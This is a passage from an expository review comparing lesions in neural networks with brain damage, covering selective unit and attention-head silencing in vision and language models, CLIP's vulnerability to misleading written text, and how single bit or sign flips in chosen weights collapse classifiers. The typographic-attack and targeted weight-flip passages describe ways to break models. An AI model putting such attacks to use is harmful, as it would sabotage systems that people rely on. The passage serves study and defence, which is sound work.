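In the ten classes that the face lesion harmed most, accuracy fell by 53.2 points on average, while the scene lesion raised accuracy in the same classes by 2.4 points. The researchers picked these classes using half of the test images and measured the damage on the other half, so that an unlucky set of photographs would not inflate the figure. Because these were only ten of 1,000 classes, their losses lowered overall accuracy by only about half a point. The total fall was probably larger, because the lesion harmed other classes too.

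As a control, Prince and colleagues silenced randomly chosen units, as many in each layer as in the selective groups. The harm no longer varied meaningfully from class to class. This does not show that random silencing is harmless, but it does mean that if recognition of dogs, for example, suffered and recognition of buildings did not, the reason must be what the silenced units responded to, since their number cannot explain the difference.

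### The classes that suffered most

ImageNet has no class called "face", "body", "scene" or "word", so the harm could show up only in related classes.

| Silenced units | Classes that lost most | Relation to the silenced category |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Several dog breeds; "seat belt" and "cradle" | Dogs have faces, and people appear in the photographs of seat belts and cradles |
| Body | Animals and articles of clothing | Animals have bodies, and clothing is often photographed on people |
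| Scene | Certain places and large objects | Close for places, looser for objects |
| Word | Insects; "padlock", "wallet" and "dust jacket" | Dust jackets carry print, but insects do not |

The match is partial, and for the word units it is poor. Silencing the face-selective units impaired the recognition of seat belts, which would not be expected if those units were used only for faces. The experiment also did not test whether the damaged network could detect a face in a picture or identify whose it was. That ability matters most for a comparison with patients, so the results do not show that the network had anything like prosopagnosia.

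The odd classes have some precedent in the brain. The researchers cite scans in which face areas responded moderately to strongly to animals, and scene areas did the same for large objects. One area that responds to written words also responds more to insects than to chairs or cars. To explain the insects, they suggest that the "word" units may mainly help recognize other things with thin lines, since ImageNet contains little text, or that early experience with thin-lined objects such as insects may prepare a visual system for letters. The first explanation is simpler and seems sufficient for the network, which was not trained to read.

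To see whether the harm could be predicted, Prince and colleagues also measured how strongly each class activated a group of units in the intact network, and compared this with the change in the class's accuracy when those units were silenced. The correlation averaged −0.57 across the four groups, so classes that activated the units more tended to lose more accuracy. Squaring this suggests that activation accounts for about a third of the variation between classes. Silencing only the most selective 1% of the face units in each layer gave a similar correlation, −0.54.

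The formula for a class's score helps to explain both the link and its limits. If unit *j* in the last layer of features has activation a_j for some image, and class *i* gives that unit the weight w_ij, then silencing the unit lowers the score of class *i* by

w_ij · a_j.

These layers replace negative numbers with zero, so a_j is never negative. If a_j is zero, silencing the unit changes nothing. If a_j is large but the class gives the unit almost no weight, the change is small, which is one reason activation alone predicts the harm imperfectly. If the weight is negative, silencing an active unit raises the class's score, so a lesion can even help a class. The effect of silencing a unit in an earlier layer is harder to calculate because it passes through all the layers in between. Prince and colleagues tested this by silencing face units in only the first five layers. Activation in the sixth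 layer then fell much more for faces than for other pictures, which suggests that face units in successive layers form a connected route.

The researchers did not retrain the final layer after the lesions, so they could not tell whether the feature vectors of different dog breeds had merged or whether the breeds only needed new weights in that layer. The same uncertainty arises with a patient who cannot recognise a face, but in a network it would be easy to test by retraining the final layer.

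### Why training produces selective units

Photographs of faces resemble one another and differ from most other photographs in consistent ways. Units that respond to what faces have in common can therefore help a network tell 1.2 million images apart. Prince and colleagues argue that selectivity arises in this way, as part of a division of labour among the units of a layer. They also found selective units under another label-free objective and in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet's labels. The choice of training photographs also affects which units develop. The network developed few body units, perhaps because ImageNet shows too little variety in people's poses and interactions.

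In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed images containing faces from the training set. They used face-detection software and two human raters to screen ImageNet for the faces of people and other primates, including those in cartoons and artworks. This left 662,619 photographs in 736 classes. An AlexNet trained on them still developed channels that responded more to faces than to any of 204 kinds of object. (A channel is the set of units that apply the same filter at different places in the image.) These channels were less selective for faces than those of a normal AlexNet, so training on faces seems to increase a selectivity that can develop without them.

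Xu and colleagues then gave both networks new final layers and trained those layers on faces. Both networks could separate faces from objects with high accuracy. They also performed above chance at telling 133 people apart, and the network originally trained without faces did slightly but significantly better. Features learned from other things were evidently useful for faces. But this network had also been trained on faces by the time it was tested, because its new layers had learned from 250 photographs of each person.

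Training does not always produce selective units. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) studied small networks whose structure they could control precisely. Dividing a network into modules did not guarantee that the modules would specialise. They did so only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and more readily when resources were scarce. Specialisation also changed over time, depending on when information passed between modules and how much could pass. A diagram of a network's parts is therefore a poor guide to which abilities a lesion would remove. Farah and McClelland's model also supports this caution, since it lost a category that no part of the model was dedicated to.

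### Separate systems and shared features

None of these training objectives required the network to tell people apart while also learning to recognise objects. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained networks to do both. Networks trained only on faces or only on objects did poorly at the other task. A network trained on both tasks developed separate systems for them, although nothing in its design required this. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees.

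The separation was partial. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages of processing used general visual machinery, and only the final stages were dedicated to faces. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, told the outlet: "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network." She concludes from the result that the brain has a separate system for faces because separation is the best solution to the combined task. In the paper itself, the extension to brains is a conjecture. Training a network by small adjustments to its weights finds one solution that works well, but a brain that develops under other constraints might arrive at a different one.

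Dobs and colleagues' finding concerns two tasks with different demands, naming individuals and naming kinds of object. Prince and colleagues' network had only one task, and its selective units remained part of a common set of features. Prince and colleagues place their network between two older theories of the brain. In a modular theory, a face area processes faces with its own features. In a distributed theory, the whole pattern of activity represents every category. The network's features arise as in the distributed theory, because what each unit responds to depends on what the others cover. But the network uses those features as in the modular theory, because recognising a particular class depends on a small subset of them. For example, many units could carry information about dogs without the final layer using most of them.

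A researcher can often train a small classifier to read a category from the activations of units that the network does not use for that category. Such a classifier shows that the information is present, but silencing those units gives better evidence of whether the network relies on it.

Prince and colleagues used the network's selective units to predict brain scans of eight people looking at 515 everyday photographs. Predictions from the face units had a correlation of 0.58 with the responses of one face area, compared with 0.32 for a network trained only to identify people. This suggests that the area's responses reflect the difference between faces and everything else more than the differences between individual faces, though the researchers acknowledge that these photographs are a weak test of responses to individual faces. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong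 selectivity* instead trained networks directly on brain responses. The network fitted to the face area was better at identifying faces than those fitted to other areas, which is hard to explain if the area has no special role in telling people apart.

Other experiments give more support to shared processing. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, took five networks trained on objects and retrained only their last layer to tell faces from objects. All five reached more than 97% accuracy, and their accuracy fell by 5 to 8 percentage points when the faces were upside down. Psychologists often treat this inversion effect as a sign of specialised face processing. Among the units feeding into the last layer, 10–20% had activation that tracked correct recognition of faces and 20–30% had activation that tracked correct recognition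 of objects, with some units in both groups. The criterion was lenient, since about one unit in 20 would pass it by chance. The last layer could also learn to identify 1,000 people. This is compatible with Dobs and colleagues' finding that object-trained networks do poorly with faces, because features learned from objects can be useful for recognising faces but less useful than features learned from faces directly.

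Wang, Gauthier and Cottrell (2016), in *Are Face and Object Recognition Independent?*, modelled differences between people instead of the effects of damage. An earlier study had tested 256 people and found almost no relation between skill with faces and skill with objects among those who had little experience of the objects. Among the most experienced, the two skills shared 59% of their variance. Wang and colleagues built one small network for each person. The person's score on a face memory test set the number of units in the network's middle layer, and their reported experience set how many different butterflies, cars and leaves it was trained on. As in the earlier study, the relation between face and object skill grew stronger with experience. The features that spread similar faces apart also spread similar cars apart, so faces and objects did not compete for units. The effect disappeared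 when the networks only had to tell butterflies from cars, not one car model from another.

Wang and colleagues did not silence any units, but their model implies that silencing those in the middle layer would impair recognition of both faces and finely distinguished objects. That would resemble the first group of Danish participants with prosopagnosia, who had trouble with cars and silhouettes as well as faces. Damage to Dobs and colleagues' divided network would be more likely to produce the pattern in the second group, whose difficulty was largely confined to faces. The networks differ greatly in size and training, so choosing between them cannot settle how the brain is organised. They do suggest that whether a lesion impairs recognition of one category or several depends partly on which distinctions the system has had to learn.

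## Removing one category from transformers and vision-language models

The lesions to AlexNet could not test face recognition, because ImageNet has no class for faces. Models that answer in words have no fixed list of classes, so researchers can test them on faces directly. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, Topo-Omni, which takes video, sound and text as input. After they suppressed some of its units, the model almost never recognised a face but still recognised bodies, scenes and objects about as well as before.

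The damaged model could no longer tell faces from other kinds of things, so its failure resembles the household robot's more than prosopagnosia does.

### A model with its units on a sheet

AlKhamissi and colleagues built Topo-Omni from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which is a transformer. A transformer splits its input into tokens, represents each token as a list of numbers, and updates these lists layer by layer using information from other tokens. In this model, a 32-layer vision encoder processes images and a 32-layer audio encoder processes sound. A 36-layer language module combines their output with any text and writes the answer.

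The order of units within a transformer layer normally means nothing. Topo-Omni gives every unit a fixed position on a two-dimensional sheet, and its training encourages neighbouring units to respond alike. For two units *i* and *j*, let r_ij be the correlation between their activations over many video segments, and let their closeness be

d_ij = 1 / (1 + distance between *i* and *j* on the sheet).

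Training reduces the spatial loss

½ · (1 − correlation between the r_ij and the d_ij),

which is 0 if similarity of response rises exactly in step with closeness. A further term in the training objective kept the model's answers near those of the original Qwen model on 4,364 videos. Neither term refers to faces, and the researchers used no brain data in training.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on the same videos without the spatial loss. It had about as many selective units, with preferences about as strong, but they were scattered over the sheet. The spatial loss therefore clusters selective units but doesn't create them. They acknowledge that a researcher could make a similar lesion in the scattered copy by listing the units one by one. Clustering the units makes the lesion resemble an injury to one patch of the brain.

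### Suppressing and driving the face units

The researchers found the face units with a test from brain imaging, as Prince and colleagues had done in AlexNet, but they used short videos. They used some of the videos to choose units in the vision encoder that responded more to faces than to objects, and others to measure those units' responses. The 339 chosen units also responded more to faces than to bodies, scenes or words. Their average responses to ten kinds of stimulus correlated at 0.88 with those of a human face area, though the human data came from only six people.

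The units preferred faces only weakly, with a d′ of 0.36, where d′ is the difference between two average responses divided by the spread of the responses. If both sets of responses follow bell curves with equal spread, a randomly chosen face would produce a stronger response than a randomly chosen non-face only about 60% of the time. The body, scene, object and word units had even weaker preferences, with d′ between 0.14 and 0.21.

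AlKhamissi and colleagues did not set the face units to zero. They computed the difference

v = (average activations for faces) − (average activations for all other categories)

and, to suppress the units, pushed their activations in the direction of −v for every stimulus, whatever it showed. Subtracting v once gives the average face the activations of the average non-face. They applied this to the top 10% of the face-selective units in the vision encoder and tested the model on new stimuli. They describe its accuracy on faces as "near-zero" and its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects as "largely preserved", and give the values before and after only as bars in a chart.

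As controls, they suppressed the body, scene and object units in turn. Face recognition fell only modestly each time, so the loss was probably not due to faces being harder to recognise. However, the researchers report only how these lesions affected face recognition, so it is unknown whether suppressing the body units abolishes body recognition. The experiment therefore does not establish a double dissociation.

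The researchers conclude that the face units are necessary for recognising faces. Their method makes this conclusion less secure, because the suppressed units still sent the rest of the network activations typical of something other than a face. A model can fail because it has lost information or because it has received misleading information. Setting the units to zero, or to their average activation, would better distinguish these two causes.

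The method also has a consequence for what the damage destroyed. If x and y are two images with activations a(x) and a(y), then

(a(x) − v) − (a(y) − v) = a(x) − a(y).

Where the researchers intervened, the model's activations for a face and a chair remained as different as before. The loss may therefore resemble that of the toy network, which mislabeled intact feature vectors, unless later layers erased the difference. Training a new classifier on the damaged model's activations would show whether they did.

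Pushing the same units in the direction of +v had the opposite effect. When the researchers drove 15% of the face-selective units, the model identified nearly every stimulus as a face. Driving body, scene and object units also biased its answers, but much less, which fits their weaker preferences. The driven model would score perfectly on a test made up only of faces, although it could no longer tell a face from a chair. A test for selective recognition loss therefore also needs pictures of other things, to show whether a correct "face" answer reflects recognition.

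AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested general ability with OmniBench, a set of questions that require a model to combine an image, a sound and a text. Topo-Omni scored 43.8%, the copy without the spatial loss 43.7%, and the original Qwen model 43.4%, so arranging the units on a sheet did no measurable harm. All three models were undamaged, however, and the researchers report no test of reasoning or conversation after the face lesion.

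Text bypasses the damaged vision encoder and goes straight to the language module, so the damage cannot affect the quality of a conversation without pictures. Even a fluent conversation of this kind would provide no evidence about the model's perception of faces. Whether the model would still reason well about a picture containing a face is unknown. Its language module would have the same weights as before but would be working from a faulty description of the picture.

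### Three attention heads behind one label

A lesion can also target the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. These parts are called attention heads, and each layer has several. For each token, a head divides its attention among the available tokens in shares that add up to 1. It then mixes information from those tokens in the same proportions and adds the result to the token's list of numbers. If r_l is a token's list after layer *l*, then

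r_l = r_(l−1) + (the sum of the contributions of all heads in the layer) + m_l,

where m_l comes from a further block of the layer that processes each token separately. Because the contributions simply add up, a researcher can weaken one head and leave the others' contributions in that layer as they were.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, used this to disable single labels in ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with 144 heads that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. An extra token, the class token, gathers information about the whole image and supplies the feature vector for the final classification layer, which has a row of weights for each label. The researchers passed 200 training photographs with one label, such as "tabby cat", through the network. For each head, they measured the cosine of the angle between its contribution to the class token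 and the label's row of weights (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). They averaged the cosines over the photographs and picked the three heads with the highest averages. For "tabby cat", these heads were mainly in the transformer's last layers.

They then multiplied the contributions of the three heads by a number *s* between −1 and 1. At 1 the network is intact, and at 0 the heads contribute nothing. A negative *s* reverses their contributions, so evidence for a tabby cat becomes evidence against one. Setting *s* to −1 therefore does more than remove information, as does suppressing Topo-Omni's face units. As they lowered *s*, accuracy on the target label fell to 0%.

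If *a* is the combined contribution of the three heads and w_c is the row of weights for class *c*, then the score of that class falls by roughly

(1 − s) · (w_c · a).

This ignores the intervention's effects on later computations. The formula applies to every class, so the lesion also lowers the score of any other label whose row points in a similar direction to *a*. The rows for a great white shark and a tiger shark are probably similar, and heads that support one label are likely to support the other.

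Su and colleagues did find harm beyond the target label. The error rate on the full set of test images rose by an amount that varied with the target label, and they hypothesize that the network had also lost similar categories. They show the size of the rise only in a chart. Losing the target label can account for at most 0.1 percentage points, so any larger rise must come from other labels. Accuracy by class after each lesion would show whether the harmed labels were similar to the target.

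Su and colleagues call the effect selective on average, and the low overall error broadly supports this. But they report no comparison with three randomly chosen heads in the vision transformer. That comparison is needed even though the lesion is small, because equally small changes can destroy all of a network's output. They also acknowledge that their method finds heads by correlation, so the three heads may include some that the network does not need for the label, or leave out some that it does.

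Su and colleagues applied the same method to a language model, Gemma-2-2B-IT. After they reversed five attention heads associated with dogs and asked which animal barks, the model answered in fluent English that the best-known one was the hummingbird. After they reversed five heads associated with San Francisco, it listed New York, London and Chicago among the cities of California, so the damage had evidently affected its knowledge of Californian geography as well as of one city. These are single examples, but they suggest that harm to neighbouring concepts can occur in language models as well as image models. The researchers tested skills such as coding only after strengthening a different set of heads, associated with reasoning.

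### Weakening a model's ability to read

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) deliberately caused a selective loss of recognition in CLIP as a safety measure. CLIP is a family of networks trained on images and their captions. It turns images and texts into feature vectors and labels an image by finding the text whose vector matches best. It also responds to writing inside the image, so a note stuck to an object can lead it to label the object with the word on the note. Security researchers call this a typographic attack.

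The researchers first trained small classifiers on the class token at each layer. Information about the object in the photograph built up gradually, while information about a word written across it appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the image fell on the text. They silenced heads one at a time, starting with the one that had the highest share. They skipped a head if silencing it did not make CLIP more resistant to misleading words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs of 100 ImageNet classes fell by a full percentage point.

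In the five sizes of CLIP tested, this procedure silenced between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads. In the largest model, it silenced 26 of 576 heads.

| Test of the largest model | Intact | After the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs from 100 ImageNet classes | 85.1% | 84.7% |
| The same kind of photograph with a wrong label written on it | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| Recognising a word in a photograph, given a short list of candidates | 74.8% | 54.5% |

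Word recognition fell by 8 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model and the length of the list. The largest model still recognised more than half of the words.

The lesion had little effect on object recognition partly because the procedure stopped before that effect could grow. This result shows that a lesion with this pattern exists, but not that reading and object recognition use separate heads throughout. Hufe and colleagues obtained better evidence by testing the models on types of food and aircraft, using photographs that had played no part in choosing the heads. Accuracy usually stayed within a point of its original value and fell by at most 1.7 points. They report no control lesion of randomly chosen heads.

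The same procedure helped a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions. Misleading text had lowered its accuracy on one set of images from 84.1% to 62.1%, and silencing the heads raised it to 81.4%. Losing the ability to read improves such a model, provided that its users know about the loss and never need the model to read.

CLIP does not answer questions, so the experiment could not test reasoning or conversation. Many vision-language models use CLIP as their vision encoder, but they also draw on the tokens for individual image patches. Hufe and colleagues blocked the heads only from adding information to the class token, and they warn that information about written text could still reach a larger model through the patch tokens. An assistant built on the damaged CLIP might therefore read quite well, even though someone who had tested only the encoder would expect it to read poorly.

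### When the lost ability is copying

Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, looked for reading heads in complete vision-language models. They asked each model to transcribe text, tables and formulas from images. A head scored a hit if, as the model wrote a correct piece of text, the head's attention was highest on the part of the image where that text appeared. The researchers ranked the heads by number of hits, and separately by how often each head located and copied words from a long passage of plain text, with no image.

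The two rankings were similar. In Qwen2-VL-2B, which has 336 heads in its language part, the top 20 heads for copying from plain text included 13 of the top 20 for reading text in images, 17 of the top 20 for tables and 15 of the top 20 for formulas. Silencing the copying heads raised the error in transcribed text from 0.11 to 0.62, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Silencing the top 20 heads for reading text in images also impaired the model's work with plain text, reducing the share of words it recovered from a passage from 91% to 36%.

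To test whether these heads matter for vision in general, Huangfu and colleagues used POPE, a set of questions about whether particular objects are present in a picture. They silenced the heads that appeared in both rankings and compared the effect with silencing the same number of random heads in each layer. The targeted lesion did not do significantly more harm than the random ones for any of the three kinds of transcription. A small effect could still exist, and POPE does not cover finer visual skills. Even so, this is a better control than the other head lesions have, because it rules out both the size of the damage and its depth in the network as explanations.

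In tests with pictures alone, the model seemed to have selectively lost the ability to read, because it failed to transcribe words but could still judge which objects were present. The test with plain text showed that it had lost the ability to copy from a source, which it needed for written words in both images and text. C.K.'s difficulty with upside-down faces raised the same possibility for patients, that someone who seems to have lost one category may instead have lost an operation that the category depends on. Conversations with a language model also routinely involve finding a fact in a long passage, so this lesion would probably do damage well beyond vision.

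The damage spread further with larger lesions. In a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B, silencing the top 20 reading heads did not affect copying from plain text, so a tester who stopped there would have called reading and copying separate abilities. Silencing 27 of the model's 448 heads reduced recovery of the right words from 100% to 41% when they were the heads for tables and to 34% when they were the heads for formulas, but only to 97% when they were the heads that ranked highest in reading running text. Farah and McClelland's network likewise showed no category deficit after mild damage.

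In a further experiment, the researchers changed the information the heads carried instead of silencing them. They made pairs of images that differed in a single character. While the model processed one image, they kept each head's attention fixed but swapped in the information it would have taken from the character in the other image. For text, this moved the gap between the two characters' scores by 4.5 in favour of the swapped-in character. The same swap in random heads moved it by 0.7, and swapping information from elsewhere in the image into the original heads had almost no effect. The heads thus transmit which character is present at a particular place. Driving Topo-Omni's face units changed that model's answer, but this swap never changed Qwen2-VL's, so other parts of Qwen2-VL must carry enough information to outweigh the heads.

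### Naming errors in a damaged model and in patients

These lesions all began with a search for units or heads linked to one ability. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients — and Where They Don't*, damaged a model without choosing a category. They compared its errors in naming the 175 pictures of the Philadelphia Naming Test with those of 88 people who had aphasia, a loss of language from brain damage, after a stroke.

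The model was LLaVA 1.6, which joins CLIP's vision encoder to a language model of 40 layers. The researchers picked a share of the units in one language layer, between 10% and 100%, and replaced each weight *w* of those units with

w · (1 + ε),

where ε is a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. If the noise levels they give, 1.1 to 2.0, are standard deviations, this reverses the sign of between 18% and 31% of the affected weights. They repeated the procedure with 50 sets of random numbers, which produced about 37 million attempts at naming a picture. The mildest damage lowered the share of correct names by 5 to 10 percentage points. The most severe left only 10% to 25% correct, and most of the remaining answers were empty or meaningless.

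A damaged model and a patient could make the same number of mistakes but on different pictures. Yang and colleagues therefore calculated how often each picture led to each type of response, and correlated the model's rates with the patients' across the pictures. They predicted that the rates would correlate for errors that arise in choosing a word by its meaning, but not for errors that depend on the sounds of words, because LLaVA writes in fragments of spelling and has no stage that assembles sounds.

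| Response | Example for a picture of a cat | Predicted match with patients | Match found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" | Yes | Yes |
| Semantic: related in meaning | "dog" | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed: related in meaning and sound | "rat" | Yes | Yes |
| Unrelated real word | "pen" | Yes | Yes |
| Formal: a real word with a similar sound | "mat" | No | No (0.11) |
| Neologism: an invented word unlike the target | "florbin" | No | No (0.08) |
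| Nonword: an invented word like the target | "cag" | Open | Yes |
| No response | Silence | Open | Yes |

Pictures that were hard for the patients tended to be hard for the damaged model too. The six matches had correlations between 0.32 and 0.50, so the model's rates account for roughly 10% to 25% of the variation between pictures in the patients' rates.

The pattern supports the researchers' claim that choosing a word and assembling its sounds are separate stages, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the standard theory of naming also treats an invented word that resembles the target as an error of sound, yet these errors did match. The researchers had left open whether they would, so the result does not refute the claim, but it makes the boundary between the stages less clear. Second, the researchers' earlier work had already shown that formal errors were unusually rare in the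 damaged model, so their prediction about those errors was less risky.

The noise did not selectively remove one category, and because it was in the language layers, it could disturb any other use of the model, including conversation. It left the vision encoder untouched, so when the damaged LLaVA calls a cat a dog, the encoder has produced the same description of the picture as before. The error arises later, either in interpreting that description or in finding the word, and a naming test does not show which. Neurologists distinguish the two by asking a patient who cannot name a picture to match it with another picture of the same thing, or to show what the thing is for. LLaVA could similarly be asked questions that it can answer without producing the name, such as whether the animal in the picture barks.

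## Random faults, and the few changes that disable a whole network

The noise that Yang and colleagues added to LLaVA changed every weight of the affected units. A fault in a memory chip may change only one bit (binary digit) of one weight. The effect ranges from no measurable change to a complete loss of recognition, depending on what the bit represents and where the weight is in the network.

### How a computer stores a weight

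Computers usually store a weight in 32 bits, in a form of scientific notation with base 2. One bit *s* gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent *e*, and the remaining 23 give the mantissa *m*, which holds the number's significant digits. The value of the weight is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m / 2^23).

Hong and colleagues use the number 0.15625 as an example. It equals 1.25 × 2^−3, so its stored exponent is 124. A bit flip changes one of the 32 bits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and how much the number changes depends heavily on which bit flips.

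| Bit that flips in 0.15625 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.15625 |
| Top bit of the exponent (0 to 1) | 1.25 × 2^125, or about 5 × 10^37 |
| Second bit of the exponent (1 to 0) | 1.25 × 2^−67, practically zero |
| Lowest bit of the exponent (0 to 1) | 0.3125 |
| 16th bit of the mantissa | About 0.156258 |

Setting the top bit of the exponent to 1 adds 128 to the exponent. This bit is 0 in every weight between −1 and 1, which includes nearly all the weights of a typical network. Flipping it can therefore make an ordinary weight larger than all the others combined. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 can only shrink a weight.

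### Networks that absorb many random errors

Graceful degradation means that performance falls gradually as damage accumulates. Qin, Sun and Vucinic (2017) measured it in *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors* by storing trained networks with 16 bits per weight and flipping each bit with a fixed probability. For a network that reads handwritten digits, they averaged the accuracy of 40 damaged copies at each error rate. Accuracy was 99.6% without errors, 99.1% with 0.5% of the bits flipped, 97.0% with 1% and 92.2% with 1.4%. At an error rate of 1.2%, when more than one weight in six contains at least one wrong bit, the network still had 95% of its original accuracy. The copies also differed more from one another as the error rate rose, so the average became a less reliable estimate of any single copy's accuracy.

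Networks for harder tasks tolerated fewer errors. By the same 95% standard, a network that sorted the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes withstood errors in about two bits per 100,000, and one that told cats from dogs in larger photographs withstood one per million. The CIFAR-10 network of Qin and colleagues had 2.8 million weights, so their error rate implies that it tolerated about 900 random bit errors. Hong and colleagues cite the study for a higher tolerance, saying that a CIFAR-10 network lost no more than 5% of its accuracy when 2,600 of its 2.5 million weights were corrupted.

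In a further test, one bit of each weight served as a check, which let the computer detect most corrupted weights and set them to zero. The CIFAR-10 network then tolerated 50 times as many errors. Zeroing a weight also destroys its information, so most of the original harm must have come from the wrong values rather than the loss of the right ones.

These results depend on how Qin and colleagues stored the weights. They divided the range between a network's smallest and largest weights into equal steps and stored each weight as a step number, so a single flip could shift a weight by at most half the range. They rejected the usual format because one flip in its 16-bit version can turn 0.33 into 21,840, which would ruin the network.

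A sign flip is also a limited change, since it alters a weight by twice its size. When Galil and colleagues flipped the signs of 100,000 random weights, many ImageNet classifiers were little affected, but 16 lost at least half their accuracy. Exempting a small share of the weights, those with the largest absolute values, prevented much of this harm, while exempting 20% of the weights at random hardly helped. Most of the damage evidently came from a few large weights that happened to be flipped.

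### Why small random changes do little

The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. Let L(w) be the loss of a network with *d* weights, and let g be its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest. For a small change δ,

L(w + δ) − L(w) ≈ g · δ = |g| |δ| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the change and the gradient. A change in the direction of the gradient has cos θ = 1, the largest possible value.

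For a random change, cos θ is usually tiny. Choose *d* perpendicular axes, one of them along the gradient. The squared cosines of the angles between δ and the axes add up to 1, and a random change favours no axis, so each squared cosine averages 1/*d*. The typical size of cos θ is therefore

1 / √d.

ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, has about 25.6 million weights, the square root of which is about 5,060. To a first approximation, a random change therefore has about 1/5,000 of the effect of an equally large change along the gradient. Half of all random changes point partly against the gradient and slightly reduce the loss.

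The same average holds for a change to one randomly chosen weight. The cosine between this change and the gradient is g_i / |g|, apart from the sign. The squares of these cosines also add up to 1 over all the weights, but they need not be similar in size. If a few weights account for most of the gradient, a random choice will probably miss them, but a search can find them.

At the end of training the gradient is close to zero, so the curvature of the loss matters more than its slope. Galil and colleagues derive the effect of a sign flip from this. Flipping the sign of weight w_i changes it by −2w_i, and if one ignores interactions between weights, the loss rises by about

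2 · w_i² · H_ii,

where H_ii is the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight. A weight twice as large does four times the damage if the curvature is the same. Most weights in a trained network are small, so a random flip usually costs little.

Both formulas describe the loss only near the trained weights, so they do not apply when a weight jumps from 0.15625 to 5 × 10^37. Even 1/5,000 of the effect of such a jump would be enormous. If one of the products that a unit adds up is around 10^37, the others no longer affect the sum. The unit passes this huge number on, and later layers compute almost everything from it, so the resulting label may hardly depend on the image.

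### A damaging bit in about half the weights

Hong and colleagues tested how often flipping a single bit seriously harms accuracy in 19 image classifiers. In eight networks that read handwritten digits, they flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time, and measured accuracy after each flip. A full test of the largest network, VGG16, would have taken about 942 days, so they tested the larger networks less completely. For the CIFAR-10 networks, they flipped only exponent bits. For the five ImageNet networks, they flipped only the top exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen weights, and repeated the sampling five times. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits reduced accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. The table shows how many weights met this threshold.

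| Network | Task | Number of weights | Vulnerable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit reader | Handwritten digits | 21,840 | 50.2% |
| The same design, letting negative activations through | Handwritten digits | 21,843 | 99.2% |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 2.5 million | 47.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 25.6 million | 47.8% (estimate) |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 138 million | 42.1% (estimate) |

Each of the 19 networks had at least one weight in which flipping a single bit removed more than 90% of the accuracy. In the five networks where the researchers compared flip directions, only flips from 0 to 1 did serious harm, as expected if the damage comes from a sudden increase in the size of a weight.

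The share of vulnerable weights is close to one half in most networks because of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A huge positive weight usually produces a huge activation, but a huge negative weight usually produces a negative sum, which the function turns into zero. Replacing the function with one that lets negative numbers through made almost every weight vulnerable. Doubling the layers' width left the share unchanged. Training techniques that tend to keep weights small also made little difference, since even a very small weight becomes enormous when its exponent rises by 128. When the researchers stored a digit reader in an 8-bit format that cannot represent such large values, they found no vulnerable weights.

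An accidental fault can strike any of a weight's 32 bits. Hong and colleagues' conservative estimate for VGG16 assumes that only the top exponent bit is dangerous, and only in 42% of weights, so a random flip does severe harm with a probability of 0.42 / 32, or about 1.3%. If faults are independent, 100 random flips would include at least one damaging flip about 73% of the time, and 2,600 flips would include about 34. The tolerance for random errors that Qin and colleagues measured would therefore not hold if the weights were stored in the usual format.

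### Two changed signs

In the 2026 revision of their study, Galil and colleagues report that flipping the signs of two chosen weights reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 99.8%, from about 80% to less than 0.2%. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. A single flip reduced accuracy by 99.4%. They disagree with Hong and colleagues, who concluded that sign flips cannot do severe damage because they change a typical weight by at most two.

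The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hong and colleagues tested sign bits only in the small digit-reading networks, and tested only exponent bits in the larger ones. Even if they had included sign bits in their ImageNet tests, their sample of 20,000 random weights, less than 0.1% of ResNet-50, would probably have missed the critical ones. Both studies are consistent with most sign flips being nearly harmless. A few are devastating in large networks, and Hong and colleagues' argument about the size of the change fails for those few because it leaves out how sensitive the rest of the network is to the weight.

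The damage depended heavily on which weights were chosen. When Galil and colleagues ranked the weights of ResNet-50's first layers by size alone, two flips lowered its accuracy by only 6.6% and ten flips by 52%. The 99.8% result came from a ranking that also used the network's gradient for one input of random noise. Neither ranking needed photographs. Ten flips lowered the accuracy of most of the 48 ImageNet classifiers by more than 60%, but lowered ResNet-152's by only about a third. The researchers found no clear relation between a network's size and its vulnerability.

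A weight's position in the network mattered at least as much as its size, because every class relies on the early layers. In ShuffleNetV2, one flip in the first ten layers lowered accuracy by 93.9%, compared with 0.01% for one flip in the last ten.

Further damage sometimes even made a network better. Two flips in MobileNetV3-Large reduced its accuracy by 81%. A third flip in the same filter as an earlier one brought the reduction down to 47%, while a third flip in a different filter raised it to 94%. A filter multiplies a small patch of numbers x by its weights w and adds up the products. Flipping the signs of two of its weights changes the result by

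−2 · (w_i x_i + w_j x_j).

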